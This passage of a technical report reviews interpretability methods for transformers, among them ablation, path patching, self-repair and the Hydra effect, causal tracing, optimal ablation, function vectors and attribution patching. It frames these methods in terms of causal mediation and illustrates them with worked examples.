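Ablating a component means replacing its output so that it no longer carries its normal information about the prompt. If the replacement comes from the matched reference prompt, ablation is the same as noising.

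Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated groups of heads in this way. Ablating the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75 on average, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The larger ablation did less damage on 860 of the 1,000 pairs. Ablating just the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44, so the cross-interaction between the two sets is negative:

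3.68 ≈ 4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52

The 118 heads help the model while the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong name once the circuit is ablated. Ablating the heads as well raises the logit difference by 1.08.

The usual test of a circuit keeps the circuit and ablates everything else. The resulting loss is the total indirect effect of the components outside the circuit, and it doesn't measure how those components behave when part of the circuit is missing. Wang and colleagues used a stricter test, which they call completeness, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compared the scores. Removing random subsets or whole groups of heads gave small gaps, but a greedy search found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09, compared with 0.46 when nothing was removed from the circuit.

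Cross-interactions between smaller sets show which heads depend on each other. All 36 pairs that combine an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head have negative cross-interactions, from −0.004 to −0.503. Each head has less effect once the other is removed, as we would expect if they work in series.

The results for the backup heads are less consistent. If a backup head takes over from the name movers, its total indirect effect should grow once the three name movers are ablated. For three of the four backup heads that resemble name movers, the effect changes by less than 0.02. The effect of L10H2, which copies both names, grows from 0.05 to 0.31. L11H2 normally favours the wrong name, but its effect rises from −0.36 to 0.24. The growth across all eight backup heads adds up to about 1.06, and L11H2 accounts for more than half of it.

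A negative interaction with the bypass doesn't show that a head is a backup for the name movers. L10H10 has an interaction of −0.368 but barely responds when the name movers are removed, while L10H2 has an interaction of only −0.074 and responds strongly. Vaidyanathan and colleagues needed the group ablation to distinguish these heads.

They also found that early MLPs in GPT-2 small partly compensate for each other on the Greater-Than task. They ablated each MLP by replacing its activations with averages from prompts with the year ending "01". Ablating MLP 1 lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. This excess, called the cross-interaction, was similar, at 0.194, when the replacement activations came from each pair's own reference prompt.

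### Two meanings of "direct effect"

Research on compensation often uses "direct effect" to mean something other than the natural direct effect. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines a component's direct effect as the change in the output when the component changes and every other component keeps its original value.

| | Natural direct effect | Component's direct effect |
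|---|---|---|
| What changes | the prompt | the component's output |
| What stays fixed | the component under study | the prompt and all other components |
| Routes included | every route that avoids the component | only the component's immediate connection to the output |

The component's direct effect is part of the prompt's indirect effect through that component. On the clean prompt,

total indirect effect = component's direct effect + response of later components

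In the nurse example, the total indirect effect was 1.4. The head might raise the pronoun score by 2.0 through its own connection to the output, while later components lower it by 0.6 in response. The natural direct effect of 3.2 isn't part of this sum because it measures the effect through routes that bypass the head.

A researcher can calculate a component's direct effect without patching anything. The model divides the final residual stream by a scale factor σ and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix. If σ stays fixed, a component that adds the vector c to the stream contributes

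(c · u) / σ

to the logit of a token, where u is that token's vector in the unembedding matrix, including any fixed scaling. Taking the difference between the contributions on the two prompts, with σ unchanged, gives the component's direct effect for that pair.

A component can have a large indirect effect on a prediction even if its direct effect is zero. For example, a head at the second "John" can influence the prediction at the last token only if a later attention head moves its information there.

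McGrath and colleagues also use "total effect" for the effect of ablating a component. When the replacement activation comes from a reference prompt, this effect is the total indirect effect with its sign reversed. It differs from the total effect of changing the prompt, which also includes effects through paths that bypass the component.

### Path patching

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find out which heads influence which others. This method changes one head, the sender, and lets the change reach a chosen receiver without passing through any other head. The receiver can be the input of a later head or the final residual stream. When it is the final residual stream, the result is close to the sender's direct effect, but it also includes effects that pass through later MLPs, which the formula above leaves out.

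Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. Only a few heads had large effects when the final residual stream was the receiver. Patching L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, which they called name movers, lowered the logit difference, while patching L10H7 and L11H10, the negative name movers, raised it.

An attention head compares a query from its own position with a key from each available position to select where to attend, then copies information, called values, from the selected positions. With the name movers' queries as the next receivers, path patching identified the four S-inhibition heads. With the S-inhibition heads' values as receivers, it identified the duplicate-token and induction heads, and with the induction heads' keys as receivers, it identified the previous-token heads.

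Some of the information in this circuit combines almost additively. The S-inhibition heads carry one signal about the position where "John" first occurred and another about the name. Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from prompts that altered one or both signals. Reversing the position signal lowered the logit difference by 4.54 when the name signal was intact, by 4.41 when it was random, and by 4.93 when it was also reversed. The interaction between the two signals is small compared with these effects, even though the S-inhibition heads interact strongly with the rest of the network.

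Path patching can also test a complete explanation. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* applies it to a two-layer transformer and the standard account of induction heads, in which an earlier head records at each token which token came before it, and the induction heads use this record to continue a repeated phrase. In the experiment, the routes named in the account kept their original input, while all other routes to the two induction heads received input from unrelated text. A score of 100% meant that this did not change the model's loss, and 0% meant that it changed the loss as much as disrupting every route through these heads.

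The standard account scored 28.2% as a whole, while its claims about values, queries and keys scored between 48.7% and 64.1% when tested separately. The combined score rose to 48.6% after two changes. The claim about keys was revised, and the account was extended to include the routes that carry a token, through any of the eight first-layer heads, to the values and queries at its own position. The routes in the standard account were real, but the induction heads also used a good deal of information from elsewhere.

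### The Hydra effect

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They suspected that this resilience came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network.

McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for compensation. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output at the last token with the same layer's output from another prompt and measured the change in the logit of the model's top answer. They repeated this with 15 different replacements.

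For most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. It would seem that the total effect should be at least as large, since ablation removes the layer's direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more to the answer. McGrath and colleagues call this compensation the Hydra effect.

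Late MLPs also compensated. They normally lower the logit of the top answer, but they lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted the answer was missing. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer with a direct effect of 1 would then have a total indirect effect of about 0.3.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads on ordinary text and looked for compensation, which they call self-repair. They define it as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have compensated for the other 0.3.

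"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" found self-repair in several model families after ablating single attention heads, but the repair was incomplete on average and varied a lot from token to token. Sometimes the correct token's logit rose after the ablation, so the repair was larger than the loss. The replacement activations came from unrelated text, so the results show the effect of removing a head's usual information, not the effect of a particular change to the prompt.

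Part of the repair comes from normalisation. Ablating a head often makes the final residual stream shorter, so the model divides it by a smaller scale factor and everything left in the stream counts for more. If S is the scale factor before the ablation and S' the one after it, and no other component responds, then

change in logit = (S/S' − 1) × original logit + (S/S') × change in direct effect

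Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S' is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale has repaired more than half of the loss without any component taking over the head's function. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation contributes around 30%, but they describe this figure as a share of the head's direct effect in one place and as a share of the repair in another. They treat it as a rough indication.

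They also traced some of the repair to individual neurons that normally oppose the head. When they ablated one late head in Llama-7B, the neuron that responded most repaired at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Which neuron responded most varied between prompts. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16% of the tokens examined.

Self-repair and interaction are separate quantities. Suppose a component outputs h, a later component responds with −0.7h, and the bypass adds r:

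Y = h − 0.7h + r

If both h and r rise from 0 to 1 when the prompt changes, the component's direct effect is 1 but both of its indirect effects are 0.3. Self-repair is 0.7, and the interaction with the bypass is zero because the later component cancels the same share of h on either prompt. The compensation appears only in the cross-interaction between the two components, so a researcher who measured only the first component's interaction with its bypass would miss it. Noising the first component alone lowers the output by 0.3, noising the later one alone raises it by 0.7, and noising both lowers it by 0.3, so the cross-interaction is 0.3 − (0.3 − 0.7) = 0.7.

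### Do components switch on, or stop opposing?

A later component could compensate for an ablated one by taking over its function or by no longer counteracting it. Both seem to happen in the IOI circuit. When the name movers are ablated, the two negative name movers have less to oppose, and *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair to them. Other heads have no large negative effect before the ablation and begin to contribute only after it.

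*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding heads of the second kind. The method ablates each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once with the three name movers already ablated, and ranks the candidates by how much the effect grows. This growth is the sum of seven interaction terms between the candidate and the name movers, one for each non-empty subset of the three name movers. The method does not measure these terms separately.

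The method ranked a documented backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads, chosen because their removal did similar damage, lowered the first figure to about 40%, so the result depends on which heads are missing. The top of the ranking still contained false positives, and average precision was 0.557 (1 is perfect).

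Gong and colleagues then tested whether the heads they had found were responsible for the repair. They ablated the name movers and held other heads at their outputs from the intact model, which stopped those heads from responding. Holding the eight documented backups reduced the logit difference by a further 0.57. The reduction was 0.90 for the eight heads that Gong and colleagues ranked highest, and averaged 0.27 for eight random heads, with a lot of variation. This is good evidence that the heads' responses sustain the behaviour in this circuit. Evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. The ranking agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average correlation was only 0.123.

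Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensating components do not switch on. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, using pairs of true and false statements that differed in one fact. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues call these neurons the core, and changed their values by varying amounts instead of always replacing them fully. Their scale, λ, is 1 when a core neuron has its clean value, 0 when it is halfway to its value on the other statement, and −1 when it reaches that value.

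At each setting, they measured how much a later unit, usually a neuron, contributed to the right verdict. A unit that switches on should do nothing new until the core falls below some level. They instead found that the contribution followed a straight line,

contribution = baseline + γλ

with a slope γ that differed between units. A negative slope means that the unit contributes more as the core loses its signal, which corresponds roughly to a positive cross-interaction. Of 81 later units, 68 had slopes clearly different from zero, and 52 of these were negative. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the results at two others with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern, all with negative slopes.

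These results count against a sudden switch, at least for this range of changes, but they do not establish that every compensating unit opposed the core in the intact model, where λ = 1. A unit whose baseline equals −γ contributes nothing at that point, and its contribution then rises linearly as the core weakens. It would look like a dormant backup in an ordinary ablation study. The sign of a unit's contribution at λ = 1 shows whether it opposed the core, and Ahmad and colleagues found that some units were inert there.

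### Removing interactions or reporting them

Researchers could look for a measurement that interactions don't affect. They could choose very similar prompts, but for IOI this removes part of what they want to find. When the reference prompt only swaps the names, none of the four induction heads ranks in the top 26 by total effect, although one of them, L5H5, ranks second when the reference prompt uses new names. Researchers could instead report only the pure effect, but this would miss eight of the nine heads that detect the repeated name. They could also hold later components fixed and measure only a component's direct effect, but this would leave out most of what the S-inhibition heads do.

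Removing a source of interaction can still help when that source is irrelevant to the question. Gong and colleagues repeated their search for backup heads with the normalisation factors fixed at their values from the intact model. The success rate rose from 94.1% to 98.3%, mainly because unrelated heads no longer appeared to respond. Rushing and Nanda likewise suggest fixing normalisation during ablation, or patching paths instead of whole components.

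Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting interactions as findings in their own right, as some epidemiologists do, and this seems the better default. A study that already noises every head in GPT-2 small needs only 144 more patched runs per prompt pair to denoise them too. Comparing the two sets of results would show which heads' importance depends on the direction of the patch. With a single ranking, readers can't see that L9H9 and L5H5 both matter, but for different reasons.

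The value of an interaction does not show what causes it, though. Induction heads and negative name movers both have positive interactions with their bypass, but their cross-interactions with the S-inhibition heads have opposite signs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could interpret these values because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what the heads do, partly by ablating whole groups of them. To support a claim that one head backs up another in a less familiar circuit, researchers would need at least a run with both heads ablated.

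## Studies that replace activations with noise, averages or gradient estimates

Exchanging activations requires a second prompt that lines up with the first and differs only in the property under study. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that such a prompt may be difficult or impossible to write for some tasks. Exchange also takes a separate run for each component, and a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations, as Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note in *AtP*. Researchers have therefore used replacement values that need no matched prompt, or gradients that estimate the effect of an exchange. Some of these methods still give a natural effect, though of an unusual treatment, while others measure something else.

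### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the parts of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, that recall facts. They illustrate their method with the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle".

1. Run the model on the prompt and store all its activations.
2. Run it again, but add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle") before the first layer. Record the probability of "Seattle".
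3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back one stored activation. Let the rest of the network carry on, and record the probability again.

Meng and colleagues used noise three times as large as the normal variation between token vectors and repeated the procedure with ten draws per prompt. Over 1,000 facts that the model predicted correctly, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. They report a total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

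Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token, after layer 15, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the total effect. (Their appendix gives a probability of 15.0% after this step, which would mean a recovery of 6.5 points, so one of the two figures is probably wrong.) Restoring the output of a single MLP did very little, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs this way recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered up to 1.6. Attention had its largest effects at the end of the prompt.

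They also restored the residual stream while holding the MLPs at that token to their noisy values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding attention to its noisy values instead did not cause this change. This experiment measures a path-specific effect, and the result supports their conclusion that MLPs in the middle layers are essential for recalling the fact.

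If we treat the noisy input as the reference prompt, the third run minus the second is exactly Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a'), a pure indirect effect. The treatment is unusual because it removes noise instead of changing one meaning into another. The noise hides everything the model could read from the subject, including that it is a building, that it is American and that it is a name at all. A component that only helps to identify the subject as a landmark could therefore have a large effect here and none in a comparison between the Space Needle and the Colosseum.

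Adding noise also provides no second answer to compare with the first. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) tests both noise and matched prompts, using 145 pairs of facts. To calculate a logit difference for the noisy prompt, it has to take the wrong answer from the matched prompt.

The researcher also chooses the size of the treatment. When Meng and colleagues reduced the noise to the normal variation between token vectors, the total effect became very small and the indirect effects were hard to detect. More noise gives a clearer signal, but it also moves the component and its bypass further from their clean values, which can make the interaction larger. Meng and colleagues did not report the interaction, and they dismissed the direct effect as noisy and uninformative. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still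 uses this method, applying noise of the same relative size to every image token, which reduces the models' accuracy to chance.

### Where to edit a fact

Meng and colleagues tested their account by editing the model. Their method, ROME, changes one weight matrix in one MLP so that the vector for "Space Needle" retrieves "Paris", while disturbing other associations as little as possible. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) describes a related method, which first used causal tracing on 501 facts to find suitable layers in GPT-J.

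Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether a fact is easier to edit at a layer where its tracing effect is large. For 652 facts in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, the layer usually edited with ROME in this model, and close to zero at most other layers. Layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

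ROME left little variation to explain because its average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. The result is more convincing for the other editing methods and goals, where the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average and tracing added at most 3.2 points. Tracing added only about 3 points even for the goal of making the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject, which is very close to what tracing measures.

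Hase and colleagues conclude that the two methods test different things. Tracing shows where activations carry the information during a run, but an edit at an earlier or later layer can override that information. They still credit tracing with drawing attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works better than at other tokens.

Later results are mixed. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites follow-up work that also found tracing a poor guide, and uses gradients to choose layers instead. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing located the Eiffel Tower's city at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. However, *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that edits worked better at the layers and words with larger tracing effects. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.98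 between tracing and editing success in the model LLaDA, but 0.33 in Dream.

These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the two positive results come from comparing averages across layers or positions, while Hase and colleagues compared individual facts at the same layer. Average tracing effects could help identify a good region for editing even if the trace for a particular fact adds no further information.

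### Fixing a component at a constant

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the component's average output over a set of prompts, which may be a value no single prompt produces. In both cases the researcher picks a constant m and measures Y(a) − Y(a, m). This difference equals the total indirect effect if m equals M(a'), but m usually doesn't equal M(a').

A constant belongs to the controlled effects, which hold the component at the same value on both prompts. Subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect and rearranging gives

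total effect − controlled direct effect = [Y(a) − Y(a, m)] − [Y(a') − Y(a', m)]

which is the effect of the ablation on the clean prompt minus its effect on the reference prompt. Epidemiologists call this the portion eliminated. Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, explains why it is not an indirect effect: it can be large even when the treatment never changes the mediator.

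Suppose a head outputs h = 1 on both prompts, the paths that bypass it carry r = 1 on the clean prompt and r = 0 on the reference prompt, and the score is Y = hr. Setting h to zero lowers the clean score from 1 to 0 and leaves the reference score at 0, so the portion eliminated is 1, the entire total effect. Both indirect effects are zero because h is the same on both prompts, so swapping its values doesn't change the score. The head is necessary for the output, but it transmits none of the difference between the prompts.

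Li and Janson describe how a replacement can do damage by deleting information about the prompt or by inserting misleading information, which they call spoofing. To minimize spoofing, they propose optimal ablation, which uses the constant that changes the model's predictions least on average. No replacement independent of the prompt can do less damage, because the average loss from a random draw is an average of the losses from fixed values, and that average cannot be lower than the loss from the best fixed value.

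In the example above, the best constant is 1, so optimal ablation correctly finds that the head transmits nothing. Li and Janson compared the methods on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, using exchange with three-name prompts as the standard.

| Replacement | Rank correlation with exchange | Loss from optimal ablation as a share of this method's loss (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
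| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Random draw | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Best constant | 0.907 | 100% |

For a typical component, then, about two thirds of the loss from mean ablation and almost nine tenths of the loss from zero ablation come from the choice of replacement rather than the missing information. The loss measures only the size of any departure from the model's normal predictions, so a head that works against the right answer counts as important just as one that supports it does. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, also uses learned constants of this kind to search for circuits.

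### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, used averages to restore a behaviour rather than disrupt it. Their prompts contain several worked examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, followed by a new word. For the reference prompts, they shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task.

They averaged each head's output at the last token over correct prompts for a task, inserted this average into runs on shuffled prompts, and measured the increase in the probability of the right answer. With m̄ for the average of M(a), this is

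Y(a', m̄) − Y(a')

A pure indirect effect would use the head's output on the matching correct prompt. Todd and colleagues use an average instead, which removes any information in that output about the particular word in the question. This suits their purpose, since they wanted the part that represents the task, but it can underestimate the effect of a head that combines the task with the word.

They selected the 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads with the largest average effects, added up these heads' average outputs for a task, and called the sum a function vector. They added this vector to the residual stream at layer 9. The table gives average accuracy over six tasks, counting only questions that the model answers correctly after ten proper examples.

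| | Shuffled examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J unchanged | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| With the average residual stream added | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| With the function vector added | 90.8% | 57.5% |

The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After 'The word "x", means', it raised the rate of correct antonyms from 1.5% to 55.2%.

This is good evidence that the vector is enough to trigger the task. It does not measure mediation, because adding a vector to the stream does not replace the ten heads' own outputs. Measuring how much of the examples' effect depends on these heads would require running the model on correct examples while holding the heads' outputs at their values from the shuffled examples. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) uses the same kind of averages to find the heads but builds a separate vector from each prompt, which preserves differences between prompts that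 an average would hide.

### Drawing the activation at random

Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another, randomly chosen prompt. McGrath and colleagues used it to study the Hydra effect. Mueller and colleagues describe it as mean ablation with a sample size of one, though each draw, unlike most averages, is a value the component actually produces.

The method resembles the interventional effects used in medicine. Write G(a') for a random draw from the values the mediator takes under a'. The interventional indirect effect is the average of

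Y(a, G(a)) − Y(a, G(a'))

Both terms contain a random draw, whereas resample ablation starts from an ordinary run. On average,

Y(a) − Y(a, G(a')) = [Y(a) − Y(a, G(a))] + [Y(a, G(a)) − Y(a, G(a'))]

The first bracket is the effect of giving the component a value from the wrong clean prompt, and the second is the interventional effect. If the draws come from the same set of prompts that the researcher is testing, as in Li and Janson's comparison, the second bracket is zero. The experiment then has no treatment, and it measures how much the model relies on the component's value matching the rest of the prompt.

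Miles criticises interpreting the interventional indirect effect as mediation. A measure of mediation should be zero if the treatment does not affect the outcome through the mediator in any individual. The natural indirect effect is always zero in this case, but the interventional indirect effect may not be. In the example below, a study uses two equally common types of prompt pair.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
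|---|---|---|
| Component's value on the reference prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Component's value on the clean prompt | 1 | 0 |
| Output | always 0 | equal to the component's value |
| Natural indirect effect | 0 | 0 |
| Average of Y(a, G(a)) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average of Y(a, G(a')) | 0 | 0 |

The prompt changes the component only in type 1 pairs, and the component affects the output only in type 2 pairs, so no pair has an indirect effect. However, a component value drawn at random from the clean prompts has a 50% chance of being 1, which raises the output in type 2 pairs. The interventional effect is therefore 0.25 on average. Miles proves that the error can come arbitrarily close to this value in either direction.

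VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen, whom Miles quotes, think such cases would be extremely unusual, because they require that nobody is affected at both steps. Miles replies that researchers would have to assume this, and that the effect could have the wrong sign even under an assumption of this kind. Similar cases may be more common in networks, where a head can respond to the treatment in one sentence template and influence the output in another. Drawing only from prompts with the same template would solve the problem in this example, and matching each prompt with its own reference avoids it entirely.

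*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) relates its method to a version of the indirect effect for several mediators, in which one mediator changes and all the others keep their original values. For attention heads, this version would exclude later heads' responses to the change, which a natural indirect effect includes.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates the effect of every possible exchange from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the procedure that calculates gradients when training a network. Let f(m) = Y(a, m), the score on the clean prompt as a function of the component's value. The noising effect is

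total indirect effect = f(M(a)) − f(M(a'))

If f were a straight line near M(a), its gradient there would be enough to predict f(M(a')):

f(M(a')) ≈ f(M(a)) + ∇f · (M(a') − M(a))

Substituting this into the first equation gives

total indirect effect ≈ ∇f · (M(a) − M(a'))

The two runs supply M(a) and M(a') for every component, and the backward pass supplies every gradient.

Kramár and colleagues take the gradient in the clean run, as this report does. Nanda's post *Attribution Patching*, which introduced the method for this purpose, takes it in the reference run and so estimates the pure indirect effect. The name "attribution patching" therefore refers to estimates of two different quantities.

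Let d = M(a') − M(a). The next term in the expansion, which the estimate ignores, is

½ dᵀHd

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of f at M(a). If d doubles, this term quadruples, while the estimate itself only doubles. This fits Nanda's observation that the method works reasonably well for small activations, such as head outputs, and badly for the whole residual stream.

Kramár and colleagues found two situations in which the method misses important components. The first occurs when an attention head already gives nearly all its attention to one token. A small change in the head's query then has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero even if replacing the query entirely would move the attention elsewhere. They fix this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the computation after that.

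The second is cancellation. Suppose a head contributes 1.0 directly to the score and later components respond with −0.9, so the true effect is 0.1. If the gradient overstates the response by 10%, the estimate is 0.01, ten times too small. To fix this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the results. This finds such heads, but the score no longer estimates the total indirect effect, because a head whose effect later layers really cancel also gets a high score. They use these scores to decide which components to patch exactly, so such false alarms only add some extra runs.

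### The size of the errors

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of attribution patching's error to curvature in the layers after the component. For MLP neurons, they compared the curvature of the whole remaining network with that of the neuron's activation function. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.04). Correcting the estimate with the activation function's curvature made it much worse, with errors above 750%.

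They propose adding the missing term, ½ dᵀHd, which takes one further backward pass for each component. When d is large, they divide it into equal steps and apply the correction at each, and the bound on the remaining error falls with the square of the number of steps. They tested 14 combinations of model and task, six of which are in the table. For each, they averaged the error over the five components with the largest true effects and expressed it as a percentage of the range of true effects. They replaced one token with a random one in the factual and Greater-Than tasks, and swapped the names in IOI.

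| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, Greater-Than | 7.4% | 0.6% | not reported |
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

The uncorrected errors ranged from 7.4% to 68.7%. For Pythia-410M on IOI, the change in activation is so large that one correction step overshoots. Zhang and Wang write that a single step reduces the error for attention heads by 72% to 90%, but only one of the 14 combinations shows a reduction that large.

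The errors on the factual tasks are harder to explain. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at points between M(a) and M(a'), left an error of 63.9% for Pythia-410M, almost the same as the five-step correction. Both methods approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, so they should not both have an error this large. Either the output changes very abruptly between the two activations, or something besides curvature contributes to the error.

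Zhang and Wang also provide a warning score, the size of the missing term divided by the size of the estimate. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that wrong. The score contains the correction term, so a researcher who has calculated the score exactly can apply the one-step correction with almost no extra computation. The score is more useful for choosing which components need several steps or an exact patch.

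For example, L4H11, a previous-token head in the IOI circuit, ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved it up to 12th, and its warning score was 1.32.

The accuracy of gradient estimates also depends on the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares attribution patching with exact patching in models that control robots. The two methods' results had a correlation of 0.946 in GR00T N1.7, but in π0.5 attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect for a type of change that had a negative effect under exact patching. A few exact patches can reveal such errors, and *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) uses them to learn the pattern of errors and adjust the remaining estimates.

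### Approximation error and interaction

The error in attribution patching and the interaction both come from the output's curvature. The error depends on how the output curves as the component alone changes, while the interaction depends on how the component's effect changes as its bypass changes. In the two networks below, h and r both go from 0 on the reference prompt to 1 on the clean prompt.

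| | Y = hr | Y = h² + r |
|---|---|---|
| Total indirect effect | 1 | 1 |
| Estimate from the clean gradient | 1 | 2 |
| Pure indirect effect | 0 | 1 |
| Estimate from the reference gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction | 1 | 0 |

The first network has a large interaction, but there is no approximation error because Y is linear in h for any fixed r. The second has no interaction, but both estimates are wrong, and subtracting one from the other would give a false interaction of 2. Correcting the gradient therefore doesn't remove an interaction, and uncorrected gradients don't measure one reliably. Vaidyanathan and colleagues avoided this problem by using exact patching throughout.

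### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) needed gradient estimates in *Sparse Feature Circuits* because they had so many mediators. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary plus an error term. They treated each feature and error term in Pythia-70M as a component. People usually find these features easier to interpret than neurons.

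For subject-verb agreement, they used matched prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and estimated the noising effect of each feature. Plain attribution patching was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the earliest layers, so they averaged gradients at ten points between the two activations. They kept the components with the largest estimates as the circuit, and tested it by setting every other component to its average value. Fewer than 100 components accounted for most of the model's performance, while circuits of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of features, because the feature circuits also include error terms, each of which is a whole vector.

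In other experiments they had only single prompts, and estimated the effect of setting each feature to zero. One used a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses on data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. A person looked through the features with large estimated effects and removed those that seemed to concern gender. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy for profession then rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and its agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

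Fixing a feature at a constant is the right experiment for someone who plans to delete it, because they need to know what happens without the feature, whether or not it transmits the difference between any two prompts. Miles notes that the portion eliminated is useful for policy because it predicts how much of an effect would disappear if someone fixed the mediator at a given value.

The table below lists what the main studies computed. Where the treatment is "none", the experiment changes only the component.

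| Study | Treatment | Mediator | Replacement value | Quantity computed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | removing noise from the subject | residual stream at one token, or ten layers of MLP or attention outputs | value from the run without noise | pure indirect effect of removing the noise |
| Todd and colleagues | correct instead of shuffled examples | output of one head | average over correct prompts | pure indirect effect with an average in place of the matched value |
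| Li and Janson | none | head or MLP | constant that does the least damage | lowest loss from removing information about the prompt |
| McGrath and colleagues | none | output of one layer | value from a random prompt | effect of breaking the match between the layer and the prompt |
| Nanda | change of prompt | any activation | value from the clean prompt, with a gradient from the reference run | first-order estimate of the pure indirect effect |
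| Kramár and colleagues | change of prompt | neurons and parts of attention heads | value from the reference prompt, with a gradient from the clean run | first-order estimate of the size of the total indirect effect |
| Zhang and Wang | swapped names or a random token | heads, neurons and MLP outputs | value from the other prompt, with gradient and curvature | second-order estimate of the exact patching effect |
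| Marks and colleagues, matched prompts | singular to plural, or the reverse | autoencoder feature or error term | value from the other prompt, with gradients at ten points | estimate of the total indirect effect, with its sign reversed |
| Marks and colleagues, single prompts | none | autoencoder feature or error term | zero | estimated effect of deleting the feature |

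## Tests of whether exchanged activations reflect normal computation

In the IOI task, the S-inhibition heads' signal about the position of the repeated name depends on whether the sentence begins with "Mary and John" or "John and Mary". If a researcher copies this signal from one sentence into the model's run on the other, the model tends to prefer "John", the wrong answer.

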